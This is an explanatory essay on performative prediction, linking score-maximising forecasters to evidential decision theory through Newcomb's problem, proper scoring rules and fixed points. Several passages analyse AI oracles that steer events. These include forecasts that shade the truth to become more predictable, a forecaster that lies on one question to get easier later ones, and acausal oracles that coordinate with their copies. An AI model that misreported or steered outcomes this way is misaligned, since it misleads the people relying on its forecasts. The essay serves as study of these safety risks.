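# Self-predicting forecasters and evidential decision theory

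## Forecast scores, fixed points and Newcomb's problem

Some forecasts change the events they are about. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a well-known forecaster who announces that a candidate is almost certain to win an election. Some of the candidate's supporters may then stay at home, making the result closer than it would have been. In real elections, polls may draw voters towards either the leading party or the trailing one, and Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strong each effect is.

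A forecaster in this position has to take its own forecast into account, because the forecast is part of the evidence about what will happen. It resembles the chooser in Newcomb's problem, whose choice is evidence of how much money a box contains but has no effect on the amount. Decision theorists disagree about what the chooser should do. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the best option is the one with the best expected result given that you choose it. In causal decision theory (CDT), it is the one with the best expected effects, holding fixed anything the choice cannot affect. A forecaster that picks the forecast with the highest expected score, given that it makes that forecast, seems to be using the EDT calculation.

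In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study such forecasters with artificial intelligence in mind. One proposal for keeping very capable AI systems safe is to build "oracles", which make forecasts but do not pursue goals on their own. The proposal is less reassuring if an oracle can raise its score by influencing events.

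### Proper scoring rules

Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy requires a scoring rule, which assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome. The probabilities the forecaster states are its report, which may differ from its beliefs. (Oesterheld and colleagues explicitly assume that an AI system can be described as having beliefs.) A scoring rule S gives the report p a score S(p, i) when outcome i occurs. If the true probabilities of the outcomes are q, the forecaster's expected score S(p, q) is the average of S(p, i) weighted by q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so no report has a higher expected score than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every report other than q has a lower expected score.

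The quadratic score is a simple strictly proper rule:

S(p, i) = 2p_i − ||p||²

Here p_i is the probability that the report gave to the outcome that occurred, and ||p||² is the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. Take a forecaster that believes rain has a 70% chance and can't affect the weather. If it reports 70%, it scores 0.82 when it rains and 0.02 when it stays dry, for an average of 0.58. If it reports 90%, it scores 0.98 when it rains and −0.62 when it stays dry, and the average falls to 0.50. With two outcomes, misreporting always lowers the expected score by 2(p − q)², where p and q are now the reported and true probabilities of the event. This loss is zero only when p equals q.

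The logarithmic score is S(p, i) = log p_i, the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It is also strictly proper. In the rain example, the honest report averages −0.61 (with natural logarithms) and the exaggerated one −0.76. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily, since a report of zero for something that then happens scores minus infinity. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models, so a model that lowers its training loss raises its log score.

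The guarantee of honesty requires q to stay the same whichever p is reported, because the inequality S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) compares different reports against the same q. If q changes with p, the inequality still holds, but it no longer determines which report scores best.

### When the event depends on the report

Oesterheld and colleagues describe the dependence with a response function f, where f(p) is the probability of the event given that the forecaster reports p. They assume that the forecaster knows f and that the person who asked for the forecast does not. The function specifies only how the probability varies with the report, not whether the report causes the variation. EDT and CDT disagree about whether that causal question matters to the forecaster's choice.

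The election case shows how f works. In the model from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, a report near 0 or 1 pulls the true probability back towards one half. If the candidate would have an 80% chance without any such pull, the model comes to

f(p) = 0.8 − 1.2(p − 0.5)²

A forecaster that reports 80% is then wrong, because f(0.8) is about 0.69. Reporting 95% is worse, since the chance of victory drops to about 56%. Correcting the first report to 69% does not work either, because the lower figure discourages fewer supporters and the chance rises to about 76%. But if the forecaster reports 73.4%, the candidate's chance after the voters react is also 73.4%. A report with f(p) = p is called a fixed point.

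The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economic activity it described and so invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished private predictions, which have no influence, from public ones, which may, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. They studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied elections in a paper published the same year. All three found that a correct public prediction exists if the predicted quantity is bounded and the response function is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps.

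For a single event, a graph can prove that a continuous f has a fixed point. Plotted in a square, the report runs along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, and the two are equal on the diagonal. The curve of f starts at the left edge on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0, and ends at the right edge on or below it, because no probability is above 1. Since the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal, and every point where it does is a fixed point. For forecasts over more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed point theorem proves that a fixed point exists.

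The theorem does not provide a way to find the fixed point or guarantee that there is only one. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that a forecaster would need to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. The fixed point is unique if f has a Lipschitz constant below 1, which means that any change in the report produces a smaller change in the probability. A response function that is steeper in places can have several fixed points. For example, a forecast that a bank run will happen and a forecast that it won't can each prove correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the inquiry to general market equilibrium under uncertainty and found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless it is based on a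 very narrow class of data.

If the response function jumps, there may be no fixed point. Suppose a candidate is sure to lose if the forecaster gives her a 50% chance or more, and sure to win otherwise. Any single report is then off by at least 50 percentage points. A forecaster that tosses a fair coin to choose between 49% and 51% is still right on average, since its reports average 50% and she wins half the time. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves a much more general result of this kind. A learning procedure can efficiently find a randomised forecaster whose reports match outcomes, within a small error, on each of a chosen set of statistical tests, however discontinuous the response function is.

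### The best-scoring report

So an accurate report usually exists. Whether a forecaster that wants a high score will give it is another question. The best-scoring report is the p that maximises

S(p, f(p))

The report appears twice in this expression, because the rule scores it and because it influences the probability of the outcomes. The literature calls predictions that affect what they predict "performative", and it calls the report that maximises the expression "performatively optimal".

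With the quadratic score and a single event, the expression splits into two parts:

S(p, f(p)) = f(p)² + (1 − f(p))² − 2(p − f(p))²

The last term is the penalty for inaccuracy, which is zero at a fixed point. The first two measure how predictable the event is. They add up to 1 when the event is certain to happen or certain not to, and to only 0.5 when both outcomes are equally likely. A forecaster can therefore raise its score by making the event more predictable, even if its forecast becomes somewhat less accurate.

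In the election example, the forecaster gets a higher expected score by understating the candidate's chance of winning. The honest report of 73.4% has an expected score of about 0.610. The best-scoring report is about 68%, which keeps more of her supporters engaged and raises her chance to about 76%, eight percentage points above the report. Its expected score is 0.623. Close to the fixed point, the penalty in the formula grows with the square of the error, while the gain in predictability grows roughly in proportion to the change in the report, so the gain from a small understatement exceeds the penalty.

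In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's general framework, a predictor can do well by learning, which means fitting the world as it stands, or by steering, which means pushing the world towards a state that is easier to fit. Their counterpart of a fixed point is a "performatively stable" model, one that looks optimal on the data that its own use generates. They note that neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

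Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader can conclude very little from a forecast if the report can be far from f(p). But an accurate report may also be nearly useless, so it doesn't follow that fixed points are good and steering is bad. Perdomo constructs a case in which a forecaster's predictions match outcomes on every test but explain none of the variation in them. Its expected squared error is at least as large as any other forecaster's would be, when each is scored on the outcomes its own forecasts produce.

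### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had devised it. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both. You know all this, and nothing you do now can change what is in the box.

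| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT ranks options by their expected value conditional on the choice. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write this as

E[U | D = d]

where U is the value of the result, D the decision and d the option. If you take one box, the chance that it holds the million is 99%. If you take both, that chance is 1%. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works out the values, treating each dollar as one unit:

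One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Under EDT, then, you should take one box, because doing so has a much higher evidential value. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

The corresponding formula for CDT is

E[U | do(D = d)]

The "do" marks an intervention. One imagines setting the decision to d from outside, which cuts its links to whatever normally lies behind it, such as the character traits that Newcomb's predictor relied on. The decision then carries no news about the prediction. Write m for the probability, by your own lights, that the million is in the box. Because the choice cannot affect m, the same m appears in both lines:

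One-boxing: 1,000,000m

Two-boxing: 1,000,000m + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever m is. Becoming sure that you will take both boxes lowers m but doesn't change the $1,000 advantage, so two-boxing is ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best causally once you are sure you will choose it.

The standard case for two-boxing is an argument from dominance. The opaque box either contains the million or it doesn't. If it does, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it doesn't, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. A friend who could see into the opaque box would want you to take both, whatever she saw.

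Dominance arguments need a restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so doesn't study. His mistake is to ignore that studying changes his chance of passing. Causal decision theorists therefore apply dominance only where the choice doesn't affect the state of the world. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because the choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes. A defender of EDT will add that the choice must not be evidence about the state either, and in Newcomb's problem it is. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, hold that the causal version of dominance is false but defend two-boxing on other grounds.

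The argument for one-boxing is that people who take one box almost always leave as millionaires, and people who take both almost never do. One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. The argument is usually named after David Lewis's 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, though Lewis himself was a causal decision theorist. Two-boxers reply, as a character in *Riches and Rationality* tells her wealthier friend, that the comparison is unfair because the friend had more money in front of her to begin with. On this view, Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and their wealth is no evidence that they chose well.

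Lewis argued that there can be no reverse case, in which a predictor promises riches to whoever is predicted to make the choice that EDT condemns. Once the predictor has convincingly announced the reward, making that choice becomes excellent news, so EDT no longer condemns it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists can agree that anyone who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should try beforehand to become the sort of person who takes one box, since that disposition will lead to a favourable prediction. They still maintain that, once the prediction has been made and the boxes filled, taking both is the rational act.

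## How choosing a forecast by its conditional score matches evidential choice

### The terms of the parallel

A decision problem has options, states of the world, and a utility for each combination of option and state. A forecasting problem has this form if the options are the reports the forecaster could give, the states are the event happening and not happening, and the utility is the score.

To rank the options, EDT also needs the probability of each state given each option. In the forecasting problem, the response function f supplies it. The evidential value of reporting p is then

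f(p) × S(p, event) + (1 − f(p)) × S(p, no event)

This is S(p, f(p)) written out in full, so the report that maximises it is the option that EDT recommends.

| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Option | One box or two | Report p |
| State | Whether the opaque box holds the million | Whether the event happens |
| Utility | Dollars | Score |
| Probability of the good state given the option | 99% or 1% | f(p), if the event counts as the good state |
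| Evidential value | $990,000 or $11,000 | S(p, f(p)) |

The election example shows the calculation at work. Here are the honest report and the best-scoring one, under the quadratic score:

| | Score if she wins | Score if she loses | Chance that she wins, given the report | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 73.4% | 0.859 | −0.078 | 73.4% | 0.610 |
| Report 68% | 0.795 | 0.075 | 76.1% | 0.623 |

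If the candidate's chance were 73.4% under both reports, the lower report would average 0.604 and the honest report would score higher. The lower report has the higher average in the table because each row uses the candidate's chance given that row's report.

In Newcomb's problem, there is a dominance argument for taking both boxes, because doing so pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. No such argument favors one report over another, at least when the forecaster answers only one question. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, each report has the highest expected score when it equals the true probability, so no other report can score higher both when the event happens and when it doesn't.

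### Comparing scores and agreeing with oneself

"Conditioning on one's own output" can mean two things. A forecaster might calculate the expected score of each candidate report, using the probability of the event given that report, and choose the report with the highest expected score. This is a decision, and it is the procedure in the table. Or the forecaster might only require its report to equal the probability it assigns to the event given that report, so that p = f(p). This gives a fixed point and doesn't involve choosing the best option.

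A bank run makes the difference easy to see. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, and a forecaster that only requires agreement could report any of them. A forecaster that compares quadratic scores instead reports that a run is 100% certain, which makes the actual chance 94.6% and the expected score 0.892. The expected score is 0.82 for reporting 10% or 90%, and 0.52 for reporting 60%.

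A forecaster at a fixed point has the best report for the belief it holds, because the report with the highest expected score given a belief q is q itself. But this comparison holds the belief fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the procedure as choosing p while keeping q = f(p) fixed, instead of optimising the two jointly. If the forecaster then updates q and repeats the step, each report p leads to the next report f(p). In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 50% moves to 47.6% and eventually down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% moves to 71.8% and eventually up to 90%. The starting point decides whether the newspaper predicts a healthy bank or a collapse, and the scores don't affect this.

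A forecaster can go through this process without being aware of it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* gives a hypothetical example using the Predict-O-Matic, a fictional prediction machine from a 2019 story by Abram Demski. The operators keep asking the machine the same question. Each time, it treats its previous prediction as one more fact about the world and gives a different answer, until it reaches a fixed point by accident and the answers stop changing.

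A forecaster can also look for a fixed point deliberately. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) describes a well-known stock analyst who expects a company's shares to remain overvalued for the next month. Before publishing, he realises that his column would make investors sell, so the shares would probably stop being overvalued. He drops the column and looks for one that will still be true after people have read it. He has to consider several columns, but he checks each one for accuracy and has no reason to prefer one accurate column to another.

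A forecaster can combine the two procedures. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle with two fixed points, one at an 80% chance of A and the other at 30%. An oracle that reports its probabilities truthfully as a policy has no preference between them and needs some other way to break the tie. An oracle that maximises its expected score chooses 80%, because a more predictable outcome earns a better score (0.68 against 0.58 with the quadratic rule). Both oracles report accurately, but the second is applying EDT's procedure to the two fixed points, and it has a reason to prefer a world in which A is likely.

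### What the forecaster has to do

To choose as an evidential decision theorist would, a forecaster must have a belief about the event that varies with the report it is considering. It must also compare possible reports and choose the one with the highest expected score. The Predict-O-Matic in the story of the repeated question doesn't choose this way, because although its beliefs respond to its earlier answers, it never compares possible answers.

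A system that only computes the probability of the next item, given the text so far, doesn't do this either. This is the basic operation of a large language model. The text so far may include words the model has already produced, but it doesn't include the probabilities the model is about to report for the next word. The calculation has one result for any given text, so the model doesn't need to calculate what the next word would probably be if it reported different probabilities.

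A predictor's inference can still look evidential. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a predictive model as inferring the hidden states of the world that best explain the text it has observed, then predicting from those states. The inference can run backwards in time. If you learn that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, you should conclude that the treasure was probably there yesterday, although the discovery didn't put it there. EDT uses the same kind of reasoning when it treats taking one box as evidence that the million is inside. But EDT then repeats the inference for the other option and chooses between the two, whereas a predictor can make the inference about the treasure without choosing anything.

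When a forecaster can't affect an event, its accurate forecasts are no evidence about whether it compares reports by their conditional scores or works out the event's probability and reports it. If the event has probability q whatever the report, then f(p) = q for every p. The only fixed point is q, and under a strictly proper rule the best-scoring report is also q, so both methods give the same answer.

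A model that predicts text might still do the more elaborate calculation. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a capable model might reason about how people will respond to its predictions and choose a prediction partly for its effect. They also doubt whether "decision theory" is the right concept for a predictor's relationship to its predictions. That doubt seems sensible for a system that doesn't compare reports, but a system that picks the report with the best expected score is making a choice, and we can ask which probabilities it uses.

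### Does a prediction make itself certain?

An engineer in Demski's story, whom John_Maxwell quotes, objects to the idea of a forecast that depends on itself. The engineer argues that the answer to a question isn't really separate from the observation one expects, so the probability of an observation given the prediction of it is just the probability of an event given itself, which has to be one. If the engineer were right, every prediction would be certain to come true once the forecaster conditioned on it, and comparing reports by their conditional scores would be pointless.

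The argument conflates the event that the bank suffers a run (E) with the event that the forecaster reports 90% (R). The probability of E given E is 1, and so is the probability of R given R. But the forecaster needs the probability of E given R, which is f(0.9), or 90% in the example. Even if the forecaster reports 100%, there is still a 5.4% chance of no run.

The mistake is easier to make if the forecaster names an outcome instead of giving a probability, because "There will be a run" can describe both the forecast and the event. These are different, since the newspaper can print the sentence and the bank can still survive. The engineer's conclusion does hold if the question is about the forecaster's own answer, because reporting R makes R certain.

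John_Maxwell instead replies that the machine can't know what it will predict while it is still working out the prediction, because that would require time travel. This is right about a forecaster that hasn't made up its mind, but such a forecaster can still compare reports. It only needs to work out how likely the event is on the supposition that it gives a certain report, as the chooser in Newcomb's problem does for each option before deciding.

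### Causing the event and being evidence of it

The argument so far doesn't depend on why the probability of the event changes with the report. The reason is irrelevant under EDT, but it matters under CDT because CDT holds fixed whatever the choice can't affect.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) illustrates this with the smoking lesion, a standard problem in the field. Some people have a genetic lesion that makes them more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Smokers will then have more cancer than non-smokers, even if smoking is harmless. EDT compares people who actually smoke with people who actually don't, so it treats the extra cancer as a reason not to smoke. CDT instead compares a world where an outside intervention makes everyone smoke with one where it makes everyone abstain. The same people have the lesion in both worlds, so if smoking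 is harmless, cancer is equally common in both.

The same distinction applies to the response function. In a footnote, Oesterheld and colleagues explain how to include other influences on the event. Let g(p, x) be the probability of the event given the report p and the background circumstances x. To get f(p), one averages g(p, x) over the possible circumstances. But there are two ways to weight the average:

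Causal: f_C(p) = Σ P(x) g(p, x)

Evidential: f_E(p) = Σ P(x | p) g(p, x)

Here x has to include anything that affects both the report and the event. The causal version uses the same weights for every report, because the report can't change circumstances that were already in place. The footnote's formula has this causal form. The evidential version weights each set of circumstances by its probability given the report, and a report can be evidence of circumstances it didn't cause.

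If the report gives the forecaster no evidence about x, the weights are the same and so are the two functions. This is the natural reading of the newspaper example. The report affects the bank because people read it, and no hidden factor influences both the report and the withdrawals. An evidential forecaster and a causal forecaster will then both calculate that a report of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely, and will give that report if they want the highest expected quadratic score. So you can't conclude that a forecaster follows EDT just because it steers events by publishing forecasts, since CDT may recommend the same steering.

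Suppose that the newspaper's forecast came from an exact copy of the forecaster, which had the same information. The readers have already decided whether to withdraw their money. Someone who hasn't heard the news asks the forecaster how likely it is that there was a run. Its answer can't affect what happened, so the causal response function is flat. But an answer of 90% is very strong evidence that its copy also said 90%, and therefore that a run was likely. The evidential response function is the same curve as before, and an evidential forecaster has the same reason to say 100%.

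Rubi and Johannes describe these as causal and acausal oracles. Their causal oracle considers the effects of its own predictions but treats the predictions of its copies as fixed. An acausal oracle also considers what its prediction indicates about its copies and similar models. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this dependence can persist even when a model predicts the past. A prediction cannot causally affect an earlier event, but similarly trained systems may have influenced that event, and the model may expect their predictions to have matched its own.

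The two kinds of case can differ only in timing. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* describes a predictor who may have filled the box before you choose, as in the ordinary problem, or may be waiting to see what you do. Either way, the people who take one box are the ones who find the million. If the predictor is waiting, taking one box causes the million to appear, so CDT and EDT both recommend it. If the predictor has already acted, taking one box is only evidence that the million is there, and the theories disagree.

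### A Newcomb problem with eleven questions

A forecaster that answers several questions can face a true Newcomb problem, including the dominance argument that doesn't arise with a single forecast. Suppose it has to answer eleven yes-or-no questions and already knows that the answer to the first is yes. Before the session, the organisers ran a simulation of the forecaster to predict how it would answer that question. If the simulation predicted the truthful answer, they made each of the other ten questions about a fair coin toss. If it predicted a false answer, they wrote ten questions with obvious answers. The simulation is right 90% of the time, whichever answer the forecaster gives, and the questions can't change once the session begins.

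For each question, the forecaster receives a squared-error penalty, which is the square of the difference between its report and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The quadratic score for a yes-or-no question is 1 minus twice this penalty, so with eleven questions the lowest total penalty gives the highest total score. On question 1, the penalty is 0 for the truthful answer and 1 for the false one. The best report for a coin toss is 50%, which gives a penalty of 0.25 however the coin lands, so ten tosses add 2.5 to the total. The trivial questions add nothing.

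| Total penalty | Ten trivial questions | Ten coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer question 1 falsely | 1 | 3.5 |
| Answer question 1 truthfully | 0 | 2.5 |

An evidential forecaster uses the probability of each column given its answer:

Truthful answer: 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.25

False answer: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 1.25

The forecaster therefore reports no on question 1, even though its information shows that the answer is yes. It does so because the false report is evidence of a higher score on the other ten questions. The answer to question 1 stays the same whatever the forecaster reports.

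For a causal forecaster, the ten questions have some probability m of being coin tosses, and m is the same for both answers:

Truthful answer: 2.5m

False answer: 1 + 2.5m

Answering truthfully always lowers the penalty by one point. It corresponds to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, with the one-point reduction in place of the $1,000 and the easy questions in place of the million. A causal forecaster can agree that forecasters who lie usually end up with lower penalties, but attribute this to their having had easier questions.

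The evidential forecaster's choice depends on how accurate the simulation is. If the accuracy is a, the truthful answer has an average loss of 2.5a and the false one has an average loss of 1 + 2.5(1 − a). The false answer has the lower loss when a is above 70%. Newcomb's problem has a much lower threshold, 50.05%, because $1,000 is so small beside $1,000,000. Adding later questions also lowers the forecaster's threshold. With n later questions it is 0.5 + 2/n, or 52% for a hundred questions. With four later questions or fewer, the false answer never has the lower loss, even if the simulation is perfect.

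The threshold also depends on what counts as a false answer. If the organisers treated any report below 50% as false, the forecaster could report just under 50% instead of 0%. The penalty would be about 0.25, and the threshold would fall to roughly 55%.

The causal recommendation also assumes that the forecaster knows it isn't the simulation. Hubinger and colleagues mention this kind of uncertainty when they discuss predictors that might choose early answers to make later ones easier. Suppose the organisers follow the simulation's answer directly, and the forecaster thinks it has a 50% chance of being the simulation. If it is, a false answer will cause the real forecaster to get easy questions, which will reduce the real forecaster's penalty by 2.5 points. If it isn't, a false answer will add one point to its penalty. A causal forecaster that wants to minimise the real forecaster's total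 penalty should then expect a false answer to remove 1.25 points and add 0.5, so it should answer falsely. The case clearly separates the two theories only if the forecaster can tell whether it is the simulation.

The example also needs a forecaster that tries to minimize its total penalty over all eleven questions. If it minimizes only the penalty on the current question, the truthful answer has a penalty of 0 and the false answer a penalty of 1, so EDT and CDT both favor the truthful answer. *Contest*, the announcement of a $1,000 prize for good questions to ask an oracle, specifies oracles that treat each run as a separate episode. The oracle receives its reward by the end of the episode and is motivated only to do well in that episode. If each of the eleven questions were a separate episode, lying about the first would only increase such an oracle's penalty.

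Even forecasters that look beyond the present question can have different aims. Rubi and Johannes distinguish maximising total accuracy, which favours a rapid stream of easy questions, from minimising total inaccuracy, which favours having no more questions. The two aims coincide here because the number of questions is fixed.

Rubi and Johannes also argue that judging each answer separately gives less protection against an acausal oracle than against a causal one. Suppose an oracle makes a forecast on Monday about an event on Friday, and will answer another question on Tuesday. Its Tuesday answer could push Friday's event towards the Monday forecast, but that answer would be somewhat less accurate. On Monday, the oracle may have a similar opportunity to help a forecast it made the week before. A causal oracle that aims only at the accuracy of its current forecast has no reason to help the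 old one. But an acausal oracle may regard helping the old forecast as evidence that it will help Monday's forecast on Tuesday. It could then give up a little accuracy in Monday's forecast to help the old one, because it expects Tuesday's help to more than make up for the loss.

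## Causal forecasters and forecasters that ignore their own influence

A causal forecaster with a single question has no dominance argument, so its best report depends on what it believes about the event. If it holds that belief fixed, its best report under CDT is that belief. But noticing what it is about to report may give it new evidence about the event, which may change its belief.

### Finding a ratifiable report

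Suppose a promoter is very good at predicting a certain forecaster's answers. Before a concert, he works out what probability the forecaster will give when someone asks it, the morning after, whether the concert sold out. He advertises that figure, and a higher figure persuades more people to buy tickets. The forecaster knows all this but hasn't heard how the concert went. If the promoter always predicts correctly, the chance that the concert sold out, given that the forecaster reports x, is

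f(x) = 0.36 + 0.4x

The report can't affect ticket sales that are already over. But a high report is evidence that the promoter advertised a high figure, and therefore that the concert sold out.

Suppose the forecaster starts with a belief of 50%. CDT recommends reporting 50%. But if the forecaster is going to report 50%, then the promoter advertised 50%, and the chance of a sell-out was 56%. So the forecaster should report 56%, but that would be evidence for a chance of 58.4%. With repeated corrections, the report approaches 60%, where no correction is needed because f(0.6) = 0.6. A report of 60% is the only ratifiable one, meaning that it still looks best causally once the forecaster is sure of giving it. The ratifiability test goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

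An evidential forecaster instead looks for the report with the highest value of S(x, f(x)). With the quadratic score, this comes to

S(x, f(x)) = 0.536 − 0.4(x − 0.8)²

The best-scoring report is therefore 80%, although the chance of a sell-out given that report is only 68%.

| Report | Chance of a sell-out, given the report | Expected score, given the report | Expected score if the chance stays at 60% |
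|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.536 | 0.440 |

The evidential forecaster compares the numbers in the third column and prefers 80%. A causal forecaster that expects to report 60% compares the numbers in the last column and prefers 60%. It could not settle on 80%, because if it were sure that it would report 80%, it would believe that the concert had a 68% chance of selling out. Given that belief, reporting 68% has an expected score of 0.565, which is higher than the expected score for reporting 80%.

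Over many concerts, the forecasters that report 80% will score higher on average. A defender of the causal forecaster can reply, as two-boxers do, that the others had an easier task and that each would have scored even higher by reporting 68%.

### The oracle game

Oesterheld and colleagues represent the causal forecaster's problem as a game in which two players choose simultaneously. One picks a report p and receives the score S(p, q). The other picks a belief q and receives S(q, f(p)).

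The players can be two parts of the same system. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson describe an earlier version of the game for yes-or-no events, in which one module of an AI system makes its predictions and another updates its beliefs. The belief module can use any objective that is optimized at q = f(p), not just a scoring rule.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. A short proof shows that the equilibria of this game are the fixed points of f:

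- Suppose that p* and q* form an equilibrium. The scoring rule is strictly proper, so the player who picks the belief does best by matching f(p*), which means that q* = f(p*). The player who picks the report does best by matching the belief, which means that p* = q*. It follows that p* = f(p*).
- Now suppose that p* = f(p*), and let q* = p*. Each player is already matching the probability that determines their expected score, so neither can gain by changing.

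Performative stability, the counterpart of a fixed point in the general framework, has a simple form for forecasts. A report p* is performatively stable if no other report p has a higher value of

S(p, f(p*))

The probability of the event stays at f(p*) while the forecaster considers alternatives to p*, whereas in S(p, f(p)) it can change with p. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best prediction is then f(p*), so p* can be performatively stable only if p* = f(p*).

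A performatively stable report may still be hard to reach. In the bank-run example, all three fixed points are performatively stable, but a forecaster that keeps correcting itself drifts away from 60% unless it starts exactly there.

If the forecaster expects to report 60%, and its report is evidence about the run but doesn't affect it, CDT gives it no reason to change. An evidential forecaster would prefer to report 10%. But the causal forecaster believes a run is 60% likely whatever it reports, so it expects a report of 10% to score 0.02 and a report of 60% to score 0.52. Several reports can be ratifiable at once, and ratifiability doesn't rank them.

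According to Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecaster could be playing the oracle game if it follows CDT and believes that the connection between its report and the event isn't causal. Its report then affects its score only through p, and the only ratifiable reports are equilibria of the game. They say that a causal theory of rational belief discussed by Hilary Greaves (2013) would give the same answers, and that the best-scoring report corresponds to an evidential theory.

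CDT and EDT differ here only if the connection isn't causal. If the forecaster publishes its own figure before the concert and people buy tickets because of it, CDT recommends the same steering as EDT, and both forecasters report 80%.

Treutlein and Hudson prefer forecasters that end up at fixed points to those that maximise their expected score, because the first kind reports what it believes and doesn't choose between fixed points to serve a goal. They warn that the search for a fixed point may involve optimising outcomes, so an oracle that predicts only what it can't influence would be even safer.

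### Moving first

The equilibria change if the player who picks the report moves first and the other player sees the report before picking a belief. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, and Perdomo and colleagues introduced a version of it for performative prediction in 2020. The second player will answer any report p with the belief f(p). The first player knows this, so it will give the best-scoring report, the one that maximises S(p, f(p)).

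The concert example shows why the order of moves matters. Suppose both players expect 60%, and the player who picks the report is considering 80%. If they move simultaneously, the other player's belief stays at 60%, so switching to 80% lowers the expected score from 0.520 to 0.440. If the report comes first, the other player sees it and raises their belief to 68%, so switching raises the expected score to 0.536.

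EDT makes this comparison, and so does CDT when one player moves first. The first player's report then causes the other player to adopt a different belief, so CDT recommends 80% too. In the simultaneous game, an evidential player could still choose 80% if that choice were good evidence that the other player had picked 68%.

### When the theories agree

The two theories can also agree when the connection isn't causal. Keep the same sensitivity to the advertised figure, but move the fixed point to 50%, so that f(x) = 0.3 + 0.4x. The expected score is then

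S(x, f(x)) = 0.5 − 0.4(x − 0.5)²

Its highest value is at 50%, which is also the only ratifiable report.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain this. For a single event and the quadratic score, the gap between the best-scoring report and the event's probability is at most the steepest slope of f times the distance between the report and 50%. In the original concert example, the report is 30 percentage points above 50% and the slope is 0.4, so the gap can be at most 12 points, which is exactly the gap between the report of 80% and the probability of 68%. At 50%, the bound is zero. An event with a probability of 50% is as unpredictable as it can be, and a small change in that probability makes it hardly any easier to predict.

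The two forecasters can disagree even with a fixed point at 50% if the event responds more strongly to the forecast. With f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x, the expected score is 0.5 + 0.4(x − 0.5)², so 50% is the worst report. The evidential forecaster reports either 0% or 100%, which makes the chance of a sell-out 20% or 80% and gives an expected score of 0.6. The causal forecaster's only ratifiable report is still 50%. The change happens at a slope of 0.5, where every report has the same expected score.

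A report can also be partly a cause and partly a symptom. Suppose that the promoter advertises his prediction on the morning of the concert, the forecaster publishes its own figure at noon, and each has half the influence on sales. If the advertised figure is a, the chance of a sell-out is

0.36 + 0.2a + 0.2x

The promoter predicts correctly, so a equals x, and the evidential forecaster faces the same f as before and still reports 80%. The causal forecaster holds a fixed but counts the effect of x. Its only ratifiable report is 65%, and the chance of a sell-out is then 62%. A ratifiable report therefore isn't always accurate. A causal forecaster also exaggerates, but only to exploit the influence it takes to be causal.

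### A forecast that defeats itself

Some forecasts make themselves less likely to be correct. According to *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes*, a seemingly accurate prediction that a pneumonia patient is at low risk can be self-defeating because it can mislead the staff who decide on treatment.

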